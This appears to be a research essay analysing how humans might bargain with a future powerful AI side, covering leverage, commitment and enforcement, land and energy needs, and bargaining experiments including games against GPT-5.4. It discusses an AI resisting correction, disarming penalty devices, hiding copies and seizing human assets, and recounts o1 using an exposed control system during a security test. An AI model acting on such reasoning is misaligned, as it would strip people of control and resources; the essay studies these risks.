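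Delivering benefits early also moves the risk to the AI side, because humans could accept the cures and then halt AI development anyway. The two sides could avoid this by trading in steps, with the AI side delivering some benefits for each increase in capability that humans allow. Either side could stop if the other cheated, and neither would ever have much at risk. Nothing in the arrangement would bind the AI side after the last step, so humans would need to receive everything they were owed before allowing that step.

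*Placing assets out of reach* means ensuring that the AI side would lose more by seizing them than it would gain. Suppose humans keep farms, reactors and workshops behind defences, and the AI side values them at 3 units. If it would lose 5 units by storming them, they are safe. If better weapons cut that loss to 1 unit, they are no longer safe, even if humans have maintained the defences. Growth alone could also make them unsafe by making energy and materials more valuable. The defences would have to improve as fast as the AI side's means of attack, and humans are unlikely to manage that without help from AIs. Humans could choose assets that AIs value little instead, but people and computers both need energy, so the AI side would always value some of what humans most need.

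*Penalties triggered by breach* take the decision to punish out of human hands, so the AI side cannot call humans' bluff when they cannot win. If breaking the terms would automatically wipe out power stations and data centres worth 8% of the stake, the AI side does better by keeping to any terms that leave humans less than 8%. In the main example, 8% is the most that humans with no chance of winning could get, and automatic penalties give them a way to bargain up to it.

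A penalty can't deter more than the AI side would have to spend to disarm it. If the AI side can find the device and switch it off for 1% of the stake, the device protects a human share of 1%, however much damage it could have done. Building spare power stations would limit the penalty in the same way. If the penalty could go off by mistake, the AI side would also have a reason to remove it, and perhaps the people who maintained it. Like other leverage, these penalties fade, though more slowly if they are built to grow with the AI side's wealth.

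Salib and Goldstein offer a more modest version. Fines cannot deter an AI that owns nothing. Once it owns property, a court can fine it for fraud or violence, as courts fine companies. This could keep moderately powerful AIs honest with one another and with people, for as long as the court can collect the fines.

### Who enforces the terms

Somebody has to run the courts, guard the assets and count the votes. Mohseni argues that once humans have lost their leverage, a law can still protect them only if it is backed by another AI or by a constraint inside the AI itself. Protection by another AI depends on whether that AI cares about humans, and he counts an internal constraint as a form of alignment. In his view, binding institutions therefore only move the alignment question to the enforcer.

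He doesn't dwell on the possibility that an enforcer might protect humans for selfish reasons. Suppose two rival AIs each hold 49% of the stake and humans hold 2%. If either rival seized the human part, it would hold 51% and could threaten the other, so each has a reason to defend humans against the other. But the rivals could instead agree to take 1% each, much as Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland among themselves in the eighteenth century.

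The argument from law and precedent relies on this kind of self-interest, so it survives Mohseni's objection if there are many AIs and no convenient way to exclude humans from the rules. But it protects only small shares. In his model, an institution that discourages dispossession simply adds to what the AI side would lose from conflict. If a fully independent AI side would lose 3% of its output by breaking the law, the law can protect a human share of up to 3%. That would not be enough for humans who need 10% to be as well off as before AI.

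Trade contracts hold because each side wants to keep trading, so they stop working when human goods and labour are no longer worth buying. Trade could still help the two sides avoid war during the years when their power is roughly equal, and a good deal could be paid up front in that time. A vote alone can't constrain a party that is able to ignore the result. Humans don't need enforcement to keep the cures and knowledge they already have.

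The remaining option is to build the constraint into the AI itself. DiGiovanni lists some ways AIs might make commitments to one another. They could train their successors to follow particular rules, write strong norms of impartiality into a public specification of how a model should behave, or use tools that read a model's inner workings to prove that it has bound itself. He assumes that these commitments are fully credible, but humans would have to check them in a system they might barely understand.

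A built-in rule may still be less demanding than the near-perfect alignment that Mohseni's model requires of a very capable AI with insatiable goals. An AI that treated "leave humans their 5%" as a fixed limit would not consider what it could gain by taking that share, just as an honest borrower doesn't recalculate each month whether to repay. But it would have a strong incentive to find a reading of the rule that let it keep more, or to build a successor without the rule, so the rule would have to cover what the AI creates as well as what it does.

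Mohseni points out that the terms of a commitment are themselves bargained over, so they depend on how much bargaining power each side has at the time. He therefore recommends building commitment devices while humans can still halt the transition to more independent AI. Such a device would later have to bind an AI that may be able to outthink the device's designers, and humans would have to finish it before they could be sure that it worked.

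## Measurements: what people need and how far AI still depends on them

Humans would have to reach a binding agreement with the AI side while they still had leverage, so it matters how much leverage they have now and how much land and energy they would need to keep. Governments measure farmland and energy use fairly well, but there is much less data on how far AI relies on human work.

### A hundredth of one percent

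Barnett thinks humans could end up with a very small fraction of all resources and still be well off. He has used 0.01% as an illustration, not a forecast.

On Earth as it is today, 0.01% would be far too little. It would include about 15,000 square kilometres of land, or 1.8 square metres for each of 8.3 billion people, roughly the size of a single bed. The same share of the energy people use now would give each person a quarter of a watt, but a human body needs about 100 watts to stay alive.

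Bangladesh, the most crowded large country, has about 1,300 people per square kilometre. If everyone lived at that density, humanity would need 6.4 million square kilometres, which is 4.3% of the world's land, or 4.7% of the land outside Antarctica. At the same density, 0.01% of the world's land would hold 19 million people, about one in 430 people alive today.

Even 4% is optimistic, because Bangladesh lies on a river delta where farmers often harvest two or three crops a year, and it still imports fuel, cotton and much of its wheat and cooking oil. Worldwide, farming takes up about a third of all land, roughly a tenth for crops and a fifth for grazing. People could manage with much less land if they ate less meat and grew more on each field, but these changes would take many years.

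The answer also depends on how well people expect to live. More than 6.5 billion people live on less than $30 a day, roughly the poverty line in rich countries, and a settlement that only preserved the pre-AI baseline would leave them below that line. Humanity now uses about 20,000 gigawatts of energy, or 2,400 watts per person. If everyone used as much as the average American, the total would be nearly four times as high. So 4% is close to the minimum for keeping everyone alive in crowded conditions, while preserving everyone's present way of life would take most of what the world now produces.

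### The same fraction of a larger stake

Barnett's figure looks very different if the stake is much larger than today's economy. The table applies 0.01% to three stakes.

| Stake | Size in gigawatts | 0.01% of it | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy people use today | 20,000 | 2 | 0.24 watts |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 174 million | 17,400 | 2,100 watts |
| The Sun's whole output | 380 million billion | 38 trillion | 4,600 gigawatts |

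In the second row, 0.01% is nearly as much energy as humanity uses now. In the third, each person gets almost a quarter of what humanity uses today. The amount people need stays roughly the same as the stake grows, so the share they need shrinks. A need that takes 4% of the stake now would take 0.004% of a stake a thousand times larger.

Some people would be content with far less than 0.01%. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Manifold*, about how advanced AI might turn out acceptably, objected to defining an acceptable future as one with at least 20% of the greatest possible value. They expected even 0.00002% to feel great. That share of the Sun's output alone would be 440 times the sunlight that reaches Earth.

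But people need energy now, not when the rest of the solar system can supply it. An AI side would begin with the resources of one planet, so every field and power station left to people would slow its growth. Suppose its resources double each year and it leaves people 4% of what it starts with. It will then always be 4% behind where it could have been, a delay of three weeks. Leaving people a third, about as much as farming takes today, would delay it by seven months.

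An AI side with no rivals might hardly care about a seven-month delay, since stars burn for billions of years. If it were racing another AI, it might lose the lead after a three-week delay. What people need is also the largest share of the stake in these early years, though that is when they should have the most leverage.

### Seventy-seven dollars

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects misaligned AI to kill everyone, argued in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that a powerful AI would not leave people's resources alone just because Earth's needs are small beside the Sun's output. He imagined an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar panels, forming a Dyson sphere. To leave a hole for Earth's sunlight, it would have to give up about 4.5 ten-billionths of the energy it collects. Yudkowsky compared this to the same fraction of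 the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, which he put at $170 billion. That fraction is $77, and Arnault does not send $77 to anyone who asks, even though he would barely notice the loss.

The analogy shows that having small needs gives nobody a reason to meet them. Arnault could easily spend $77, so whether he does depends on what he wants. Yudkowsky adds that even if Arnault gave away his whole fortune at random, $77 at a time, he would fund fewer than three billion things, out of far more possible ones.

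Some people think AIs might care about humans slightly, which would be enough if sparing Earth takes so few resources. An AI that spent a billionth of its income on human welfare could cover Earth's sunlight twice over. But an AI that cared slightly might still spend nothing. People divide their money among many things because each extra pound spent on one of them does less good. An AI with an insatiable goal might instead get the same value from every unit of resources it put into that goal. If that value were always more than it got from helping humans, it would spend nothing on them. This is why a very capable AI needs so much alignment in Mohseni's model, even though a billionth of its income seems enough here.

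Yudkowsky argues that an AI would want all the sunlight because training it to solve hard problems teaches it to be tenacious. His example is a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden text, but the software had failed to start. While looking for the cause, o1 found that the testers had left a control system exposed, and used it to start the software with a command that printed the text.

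That is good evidence of persistence, but o1 was persisting at a task someone had given it. An AI can work very hard at a task and still stop when it is done, as a chess program stops at checkmate. Yudkowsky's better argument is about the companies. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped to the woods with one small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. As long as developers keep trying, he expects at least one AI to want everything. Whether it could take everything would then depend on what the other AIs did.

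### Work that doesn't pay for a living

People might buy their sunlight rather than be given it. Yudkowsky accepts the principle of comparative advantage, which implies that even the weaker side has something worth selling, and illustrates it with an example of two invented countries.

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
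| Hours to make 30 of each alone | 26 | 50 |
| Hours if Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 hot dogs | 25 | 45 |

Both countries save time by trading, although Freedonia is better at making both things. But Freedonia saves only one hour. If it could save two hours by taking Sylvania's land, with no downside, it would do better to take it. Trade therefore doesn't protect Sylvania unless its work is worth more to Freedonia than the land it lives on. In the same way, Yudkowsky argues, an AI could probably make more of the goods it values from $77 worth of sunlight than people could.

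Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a minimum wage either. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, responded to a demonstration of the principle by Seb Krier of Google DeepMind. The principle shows who should do which job to produce the most, but not what anyone earns. Krier acknowledged that people would need other protections to flourish. Comparative advantage applies in Africa as it does everywhere, yet about 20% of people there are undernourished and 78% cannot afford a healthy diet.

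In the comments, a critic called it absurd to talk of comparative advantage when an AI could get more by doing the work itself. The reply was that the principle almost always applies in theory but doesn't matter, since wages can still fall to zero. They agreed about what would happen to workers, so their disagreement was only about terminology.

The usual warning is the horse. Since 1890 the number of horses has fallen by 40% worldwide and by 90% in Europe. *AGI will not make labor worthless*, another post on the same forum, gives three reasons why people might do better:

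- Engines could replace horses completely, but AI can't replace people in everything.
- People can use new technology and equipment to produce more, which horses cannot.
- People own the AIs and will spend the profits on goods and services that other people can provide.

The post concedes that people could be guaranteed work and still not have enough to eat. Its last reason is the most important here, because a settlement would have to secure people's ownership of the AIs and their profits. People whose property is safe need wages much less.

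Under Restrepo's rule, pay can't exceed the value of the computing that would replace a worker, so we can roughly compare that limit with what people need. Suppose a computer that could do one person's job drew 500 watts and the machine itself was free. An employer would then pay a human no more than the value of 500 watts of energy. That would cover the 100 watts the body uses, but it is only about a fifth of the 2,400 watts the average person uses now. If better chips cut the computer's needs to 50 watts, the wage would no longer cover the energy in a worker's food. This would matter far more if people and computers were competing for a limited supply of energy than if energy were cheap and plentiful.

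### What self-government is worth

Land can be measured in square kilometres and energy use in watts, but self-government has no natural unit. One settlement might let people run their own courts, schools and police on 4% of the land but leave the AI side to decide how much electricity they get. Another might give them control of their power supply but forbid them to train their own AI systems. There is no obvious way to tell which gives people the larger share.

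An economist could ask how much income people would give up for each arrangement. Some might give up half to keep their own courts and others nothing, and nobody has ever had to name a price for the right to switch off an AI. The bargaining formulas still work if one side's preferences are used in place of a quantity, but any resulting percentage reflects those preferences. "Humans keep 5%" is therefore much clearer as a statement about land than about power.

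Self-government also affects every later bargain. Suppose two communities each have 1,000 watts per person, but one gets its electricity from a grid that the AI side runs, while the other has its own reactors, fuel and workshops. If cooperation broke down, the first would have no electricity and the second would still have most of its supply, so only the second could refuse a worse offer next year.

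The AI side therefore has a reason to offer humans higher living standards in exchange for control. It might offer the second community 3,000 watts per person for its reactors. Anyone who looked only at living standards would accept, and for some years the community would be better off. But if the AI side later cut the allowance to 500 watts, the community could do nothing about it. Humans would do better to accept a smaller allowance and keep the reactors, unless they had very good reasons to trust the AI side.

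An AI with limited goals may need few resources to feed and house people, but still not let them correct it. Mohseni gives a formula for how much such an AI, if it had all the bargaining power, would have to care about people before it would let them correct it.

Suppose half of human welfare comes from control and half from consumption, and the AI has achieved as much of its bounded goal as it ever could. If people with full control would correct the AI with a probability of 10%, the AI must give human welfare a weight of at least 0.17 before it will let them have that control. The minimum weight rises to 0.5 if the probability is 50% and to 0.64 if it is 90%. The formula for the minimum weight is *rg*/(*rg* + *c*), where *r* is the probability of correction, *g* is how much of its goal the AI has achieved, and *c* is the part of human welfare that comes from control.

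The AI in this example loses nothing by leaving people land and energy. It resists correction because being corrected would mean losing its goal. The formula doesn't include the AI's capability, so a stronger AI needs no more alignment than a weaker one. Better oversight increases the alignment needed, since an AI that expects people to use the off-switch has more reason to keep it from them. The AI would readily let people have a switch they would almost never press, but that switch would hardly protect them.

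The result assumes that a correction deprives the AI of everything it wants, and that no amount of comfort could make up for people losing all control. Many people might disagree with the second assumption. If they would give up control for a good enough life, an AI with bounded goals could satisfy them without caring about them, at least for as long as it chose to keep providing that life.

### Builders and electricians

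AI companies in 2026 still depend heavily on people to build their data centres. *AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck* (Killian, June 2026) warned that a shortage of skilled workers could slow construction despite billions in funding. Scripps News' *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch* cites a 2026 survey by two American construction organisations, in which 58% of firms said data centre projects were increasing competition for workers and nearly half felt pressure to raise wages. Skillit, a company that matches tradespeople with contractors, found that data centre jobs paid about 32% more than other construction work, or roughly $40 an hour instead of $30.

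Under30CEO's *Construction Labor Shortage Deepens as Data Centers Outbid Locals*, which draws on CNBC's reporting in Abilene, Texas, describes a local firm that lost 42 workers in one day. An electrician there said that the data centres paid at least three times what he could offer.

The 32% measures how much more companies must pay to attract workers from other sites. If construction wages were 5% of a project's cost, a 32% rise would add only 1.6% to the total, but without builders there would be no project. Workers' leverage depends on how much companies would lose if nobody came, which wage surveys cannot measure.

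Workers also can't use that leverage individually. Mohseni showed that suppliers who can replace one another bid their price down to their fallback, however much the AI needs what they supply. Companies are now making electricians easier to replace. Business Report's *The AI data center boom is sparking fierce competition for skilled labor*, a summary of a New York Times article, mentions a four-week training course run by Meta, while unions defend the traditional four-year apprenticeship. Google, Meta and the investment company BlackRock are spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. With more trained electricians, each would have less power to hold out for a better deal, even if AI needed electricians as a group just as much.

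The AI side also depends more on builders over longer periods. According to Business Report, data centres need far fewer workers to run than to build, and electricians are already asking what they will do when the boom ends. If every builder stopped work tomorrow, existing computers would keep running. But if computing capacity would otherwise have doubled each year, then after one year the AI side would have half the capacity it had expected, and after two years a quarter. Measured by the share of expected capacity lost, its dependence on builders is therefore close to zero over a week and 75% over two years. An AI side that was in no hurry to grow, or had already built enough, would care much less about losing builders.

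Some of the strongest human leverage over data centre construction comes from law. Under30CEO reports that American voters backed several limits on data centres in the midterm elections, and that the governor-elect of Texas wants to pause new approvals until residents have more say. California's governor has signed bills aimed at the industry. A state that can refuse permits can hold up a project even if its owners have plenty of willing workers. This leverage comes from self-government, and people would lose it if they gave up the right to decide how others use their land.

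### Research, chips and power

Research done on a computer is probably the easiest of these inputs to automate, because an AI can write code and analyse results without a robot. But AI companies do much of this research privately, so outsiders would need access to their records to measure how much of it still depends on people.

Nobody seems to publish an index of how much chip making, electric power or robotics still depends on people. Counting employees would be misleading, because the chip industry could be 95% automated by headcount and still come to a halt within months if its engineers left. The most advanced chips depend on machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can make, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips. In a modern chip factory, automatic carriers already move the silicon wafers from machine to machine, so the production floor needs few workers. But people still repair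 the machines and purify the chemicals, and thousands of other companies supply parts.

Power stations vary even more in how much they need people. A solar farm can run for weeks with nobody there, whereas a coal plant needs constant deliveries, and a storm can bring down lines that only repair crews can put back up. Factories have more than four million industrial robots, but most repeat fixed movements in spaces that people have laid out for them. AI's independence from people depends largely on how much of this work robots could do in unfamiliar places, including repairing other robots. Under30CEO mentions machines that now handle some of the hardest manual steps in pipefitting, which is a sign of progress but far short of maintaining a power grid.

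### How the two quantities compare

The share of work that AI has automated, even if measured perfectly, is a poor guide to how independent it is of people. Suppose producing a chip takes ten steps, and machines can do nine of them. If people stopped doing the tenth, the factory would produce no chips, so it would be 100% dependent on people even though 90% of its steps were automated. If ten factories each made a tenth of the chips, and nine ran without people, a strike would stop only a tenth of the output.

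Computing is much more like the first case than the second, because a data centre needs chips, power, buildings and repairs all at once. If people had stopped working in 2026, nearly all computing would eventually have stopped. That share is far above the 4% of land that people would need at Bangladesh's density, and well above the third that farming uses today. In Mohseni's terms, leverage comfortably exceeds need, although land is only one part of the stake. A good deal would remain possible until AI's independence reached about 96% if the need is 4%, or about 67% if it is one third.

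The ability to do damage gives humans some additional bargaining power, but nobody has measured that well either. Nine countries hold about 12,000 nuclear warheads. These weapons could destroy any data centre that exists today, but they might not destroy an AI that had copied itself to thousands of hidden sites, and using them would hurt people most. If an AI side could ruin harvests or spread a disease, it might lose much less by removing humans than by leaving them 4% of the land for good, and it would concede no more than it would lose by removing them.

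The present margin could also disappear with little warning. As long as production needs even one step that only people can do, people can in principle stop all of it, whether machines do 20% of the other work or 95%. An index of automated tasks would therefore rise steadily while human leverage barely changed. When machines could do the last of these steps, most of that leverage would disappear suddenly. A power grid that needed only a few hundred specialists would be one of the more worrying signs, particularly if the AI side were training robots to replace them.

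## Experiments: how people and AI systems bargain from unequal positions

Leverage is worth only what the other side will give up to avoid its use. Formulas for that amount assume that both sides calculate correctly and care only about what they end up with. Economists and psychologists have tested those assumptions for decades by paying people to divide small sums under fixed rules, and more recently some of the players have been AI systems. These games can show whether real bargainers behave as the theory predicts, but not how an AI with lasting goals would act if the stake were the world's electricity, because the games last an hour and the players divide only a few dollars.

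### What a refusal costs

In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, so a proposer who expected this would offer almost nothing. *Ethics in Economic Decision-Making* summarizes earlier studies in which proposers often offered much more, and most recipients turned down anything below 30%.

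This seems encouraging for weak parties, but the recipient in the ultimatum game has a lot of leverage, because a refusal leaves the proposer with nothing. The game is much closer to a case where the AI side can produce nothing without human cooperation. In the main example, the AI side would concede at most 13%, so humans who refused everything under 30%, as most players of the game do, would end up at war.

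Experimenters can weaken the recipient, for instance by letting a refusal destroy only half of the money. *Less power or powerless?* (Handgraaf and colleagues, 2008) varied the players' power in a modified ultimatum game. Proposers lowered their offers as power shifted towards them, as the theory predicts. But when recipients had no power, offers went up, because proposers felt responsible for them. Recipients did not expect this, and they preferred more power to less, especially when the alternative was having none.

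Powerless recipients had nothing to bargain with, so the higher offers must have come from concern for them. In an AI, that concern would have to come from alignment. If an AI side reacted to helplessness as these people did, humans might do worst while they still had a little leverage, because the AI side would treat them as opponents but they couldn't demand much. An AI side without that concern would keep lowering its offers as humans lost leverage. An experiment on people is very weak evidence about which of these an AI would do.

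Some proposers in these games also make fair offers only to look fair. In one version, the players bargained over chips that were worth more to the proposer than to the recipient. Proposers offered fewer chips when they thought the recipient didn't know this. AI systems might understand much better than humans what a mine or a stretch of desert would be worth in ten years, and humans could accept an offer that looked fair only because they didn't know the land's future value.

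Power can also change what people consider fair. In the first experiment of *Interplay between different forms of power and meritocratic considerations shapes fairness perceptions*, 247 people played the ultimatum game once, for 100 units that each pair had earned together by counting zeros in tables. The researchers gave the players fallbacks of different sizes. More powerful players came to see fairness in ways that suited them, but weaker players did not adjust their views in the same way. This difference disappeared when players had gained their power on merit. If an AI side built its wealth through better work, some humans might agree that it deserved most of the stake.

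### When a better fallback counts

Suppose two people are dividing £10 and both lose equally from delay, so they would normally agree on £5 each. One of them could walk away and collect £2 elsewhere. If the £2 is her fallback, Nash's rule gives her £6, the £2 plus half of the remaining £8. But her threat to leave isn't credible, because she can get £5 by staying.

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, argued that what a bargainer could get elsewhere doesn't affect the deal unless she would really take it. If two people are dividing £10 and one of them could get less than £5 elsewhere, they still split the money equally. If she could get £6 elsewhere, her partner would have to match it, but he would not have to give her the £8 that Nash's rule implies. In their experiment, this prediction did well against the one from Nash's rule.

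Their argument implies that humans can get a larger share than Nash's rule gives them. In the main example, fighting is worth 87% of the stake to the AI side. If the two sides would otherwise have divided the stake evenly, humans need to offer the AI side only 87% to keep it from fighting. They keep 13%, which is the top of the bargaining range and almost twice their share under Nash's rule. The table applies both rules to the same cases as before.

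| Human chance of winning | AI side's cost | Human cost | Human share if gains split equally | Human share if fighting is only an option to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 4% | 7% | 13% |
| 5% | 8% | 12% | 3% | 13% |
| 5% | 1% | 4% | 3.5% | 6% |
| 0% | 8% | 4% | 2% | 8% |
| 0% | 1% | 4% | 0% | 1% |

In the last column, the harm humans would suffer in a conflict no longer matters, because they would never choose to fight when they could have a share close to half, or even a tenth of that.

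This more hopeful result holds only if neither side gets anything from the stake until they agree or fight. If the AI side kept its factories and data centres running during the dispute, it would already be getting its fallback, and an equal split of the gains would be a better guide to the outcome. Mohseni's model, in which the AI carries on alone at reduced output, is closer to that case. Humans could also lose the advantage if the AI side could attack as soon as they rejected an offer, because each offer would then be nearly final.

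Patience also matters. If the AI side is so much more patient that haggling alone would give it 91% of the stake, that is more than it could expect from fighting, so its option to fight makes no difference.

Other experiments fit the theory less well. Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied the players' patience, their outside options, the chance that the game would suddenly end, and who moved first. The results largely refuted the theory's predictions, and the players often wasted part of what they could have shared. Players without an outside option demanded more than predicted, and those who had one seemed to expect this. Yet where the theory predicted a bigger difference between two situations, behaviour also tended to differ more. The theory therefore predicted fairly well which way a change would push the outcome,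 but it predicted the exact split poorly.

### Bargaining without knowing the odds

Humans might have to decide what to offer an AI side without knowing how a war would go. Pynadath, Wang and Marsella (2013), in *Computational Models of Human Behavior in Wartime Negotiations*, put 240 people recruited online in that position. Each person played four games over territory against a computer agent that knew the odds of winning. They started two games with 72% of the territory and two with 28%.

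Two of the four games followed a model by Powell in which each side had a 10% chance of collapsing in each battle and losing everything. The other two followed a model by the political scientist Branislav Slantchev, in which each battle moved a front line. In these two, people started three steps from defeat and seven from victory, with a 30% chance of winning each battle. At those odds, someone who never stopped fighting would win about one war in 400. If a game reached 15 rounds, it ended with the original division.

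Starting territory made a large difference. People who began with 72% of the territory finished with 46% on average, while those who began with 28% finished with 22%, even though the odds in battle were the same either way. In Fearon's theory, a starting division should matter only if neither side would fight to change it. Pynadath and colleagues had expected the effect because people are reluctant to give up what they already own. Humans would begin with nearly everything, so they would be more like the players who started with 72%. These players lost more territory than the others but finished with about twice as much, and they reached a settlement more often, in 66% of games compared with 43%.

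Most people began with a low offer and raised it until the agent accepted. In both models, a less informed side should do this because it then gives up less if its opponent turns out to be weak. People who took longer to settle tended to get less territory, though the correlation was weak (about −0.2). People also settled later in Powell's game than in Slantchev's, although the researchers had expected the opposite because Powell's game gave people less to learn. People may have kept testing the agent because they didn't realise that the lowest offer it would accept never changed.

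The study doesn't show whether fairness raised weak players' shares above the predicted level. The agent rejected any offer below a threshold it calculated from the odds, so appeals to fairness could not have changed its decisions. The study also doesn't report what final shares the models predicted for these games.

After the agent attacked, people made lower offers than when it had refused without attacking. If they did so out of defiance, an AI side that used force to press its demands might get less than one that waited. But in Powell's game, the agent attacked people who held 72% of the territory and refused offers from people who held 28% without attacking them, so the difference might reflect how much they had to lose.

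### When power is about to shift

The odds in those games never changed, so no player had to worry about being weaker later. Tingley (2011) tested Fearon's commitment problem directly in *The Dark Side of the Future*. Tingley paired 72 students to divide a resource that renewed every round. Each round, one player proposed a division and the other could accept it or fight. Fighting cost each player 20% of one round's resource, and the winner kept the whole resource for the rest of the game.

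The proposer had a 30% chance of winning a fight in the first round and a 70% chance from the second round on. Both players knew this from the start. The responder was therefore in the position of humans bargaining with an AI side that is still weaker but will soon be stronger.

Half of the students played games in which each round had a 70% chance of being followed by another, so the games lasted 3.3 rounds on average. Fighting in the first round was worth 2.13 rounds of the resource to the responder. Peace was worth only 1.56 rounds, even if the proposer handed over the whole resource in the first round, because the responder could expect 24% of it in each later round. The responder should therefore have fought whatever the proposer offered.

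For the other students, the chance of another round was only 30%, so later rounds mattered much less. Fighting was worth 0.8 to the responder, and an offer of 73% of the first round should have been enough to prevent it.

Each student played a series of different opponents and then repeated the series. The table shows how often responders chose to fight in the first round during the second series, when they had more experience.

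| First-round fights | 30% chance of another round | 70% chance of another round |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 0% | 100% |
| Observed, all offers | 51% | 63% |
| Observed, offers of 70% or more | 35% | 61% |

People fought more often when the game was likely to last longer, as the theory predicts. This was a demanding test of the theory, because many experiments with other games have found more cooperation when players expect to keep playing. The difference across all offers was modest and might have been due to chance (*p* = 0.08), but it was much clearer when the offers were generous.

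The theory predicted the amount of fighting and the size of offers poorly. Over a third of responders who should have fought, according to the theory, chose peace, and half of those who should have had peace fought. Proposers were partly responsible for the needless fights, because in the shorter games they offered 63% on average when they should have offered 73%. A responder who turned down 60% was therefore not making a mistake. Proposers seem to have been drawn towards an even split, as in the ultimatum game, but here that meant offering too little to a side that was temporarily strong. An AI side that thought half was fair might similarly offer too little to humans who could still win.

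People learned to play more as the theory predicts, and the gap between the two groups was larger in the second series than in the first. Tingley also ran the longer game with students on a game theory course, some before and some after a lecture on repeated games. Those who had heard the lecture made higher offers. They also fought about 9 percentage points more often, though the margin of error for this difference included no effect. Governments with expert advisers might therefore follow the theory more closely than the students did, and fight more often as a result.

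Players in Tingley's game could not slow the shift in power or make binding promises. Adding a choice to halt the shift would bring the game much closer to Mohseni's two-period model, and would show whether people give up a better future as often as that model predicts.

### People against GPT-5.4

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), 78 people, most of them students at the University of Osaka, bargained in March 2026. Some played against each other and others against GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model. In each of ten games, two players divided 100 points. The first player made an offer, and if the second refused, the second made a counter-offer. If that was refused too, the first player made a final offer. Each refusal reduced the value of the points by 40% for the first player and 60% for the second.

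The first player had the advantages of making the first and last offers and being more patient. A player who cared only about points could work out the result backward from the last stage. In the third stage, the first player could keep nearly all 100 points, which would by then be worth 36 to them. So in the second stage, the second player would have to offer 60 points, also worth 36 to the first player after one refusal. The second player would keep 40, worth 16 to them. The first player therefore needed to offer only 16 points at the start.

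People offered much more than predicted. Their opening offers averaged 41.7 points to another person and 38.2 to GPT-5.4, and almost nobody offered 16 or less. When GPT-5.4 went first, it offered people exactly 40 points in 253 of 260 games. The weaker player, whether a person or an AI system, thus got about two and a half times as much as predicted.

This is the closest any of these experiments comes to a human bargaining with a stronger AI, and the human did well. But there are good reasons not to expect the same from a powerful AI. GPT-5.4 had nothing to gain from the points, which in most games were worth no money to anyone. It knew the rules, its role and the earlier offers in the current game, but remembered nothing from previous games. The steady 40 may only reflect what it had learned from human writing about how people play such games.

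Offering 40 might also have been good strategy. In the games where nobody received GPT-5.4's earnings, people accepted 86% of its opening offers. Leaving aside what happened after a refusal, that made an offer of 40 worth about 52 points to GPT-5.4. An offer of 30 would have been worth more only if people had accepted it at least 74% of the time. A selfish player who feared a lower acceptance rate could also have settled on 40. That fear would justify the higher offer only because a refusal in this game destroyed 40% of the first player's points at once, much more than the 8% that the AI side would lose by fighting in the main example.

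GPT-5.4 also made mistakes a careful bargainer would avoid. It turned down 41 of people's 260 opening offers, and in 40 of those cases its counter-offer would have left it with less than the offer it had refused. These counter-offers typically gave the person 58 or 59 points and left the model about 42, which were worth only 17 to it after the delay. The researchers ran the model at its default settings, without asking for extra reasoning, so these results are weak evidence of what it could do if it tried harder to win.

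People made similar mistakes. In the games where nobody was paid GPT-5.4's earnings, all 18 people who refused its opening offer would have earned more by accepting. On average, they turned down about 40 points to ask for 81, which would be worth only 32 after the delay. Asking for four fifths of the total is hardly asking for fairness, so these refusals don't fit well with economists' common view that people reject offers at a loss to punish unfairness. Some of these players may have misjudged how much the delay would reduce their earnings.

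The weak side's advantage shrank with practice. Over the ten games, opening offers fell and people became more willing to accept unequal ones. In the later games against GPT-5.4, they accepted almost every offer below half. The ten games took about an hour, but a settlement between humans and AI would have to last much longer. Humans who got used to unequal terms might stop refusing them, which would remove the AI side's reason to offer more.

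Fu and colleagues also told some of the people facing GPT-5.4 that their pay might depend on what an AI player earned in someone else's game. They accepted 98% of the AI's opening offers below half, compared with 86% when its earnings went to nobody. They did not offer it significantly more when they moved first. The experimenters read these results as concern for the other participant, whose pay a refusal might reduce. Companies and governments own today's AI systems, so most unequal offers from an AI will benefit some humans, and people may put up with them for that reason. If the AI later kept the gains for itself, people might have got used to terms they would not have accepted from it at first.

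Bargaining with AI seemed to make people colder. They reported less anger and disappointment than people who faced other humans, and were slightly more likely to say they had tried to find the lowest offer the other side would accept. First players also took more, ending up with 62% of the total against GPT-5.4, compared with 58% against another person. If people press a weaker AI harder than they would press each other, that is a poor precedent for when the AI is stronger.

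In other experiments, AI systems have sometimes gained at people's expense. Fu and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Chen and Huang in which people played shopkeepers who negotiated prices and quantities with AI suppliers. Most deals resembled those people make with one another. But when the shopkeepers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only fixed-format offers, the AI suppliers got higher prices. This fits the theory that the side with more to lose gets a smaller share. It also shows that an AI system can benefit from a human's weaker position without being able to make threats.

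### AI systems on both sides

In the bargaining formulas, an AI side takes whatever it can get. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared a similar program with language models and people in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*. Each player in a group of three received ten chips of each colour. Every colour except green was worth a different, secret amount to each player, so they could gain by trading. Each player proposed three trades, and anyone could refuse. The researchers calculated the most that each group could have gained in total.

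In one experiment, 216 people bargained over chips. Groups of language models and groups of *Bayesian agents* then bargained from the same starting chips. Bayesian agents are programs that estimate what chips are worth to others and update that estimate after every reply. In the version with three colours, people got 59% of the possible gains and OpenAI's GPT-4o got 62%. The Bayesian agents got between 74% and 80% across the versions.

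The language models and people reached similar totals in different ways. GPT-4o proposed cautious trades that left the other players with much of the gain, and the other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted. People's proposals looked fairer, but other people refused them more often. The Bayesian agents asked for a lot and were often refused, but still ended with the highest totals.

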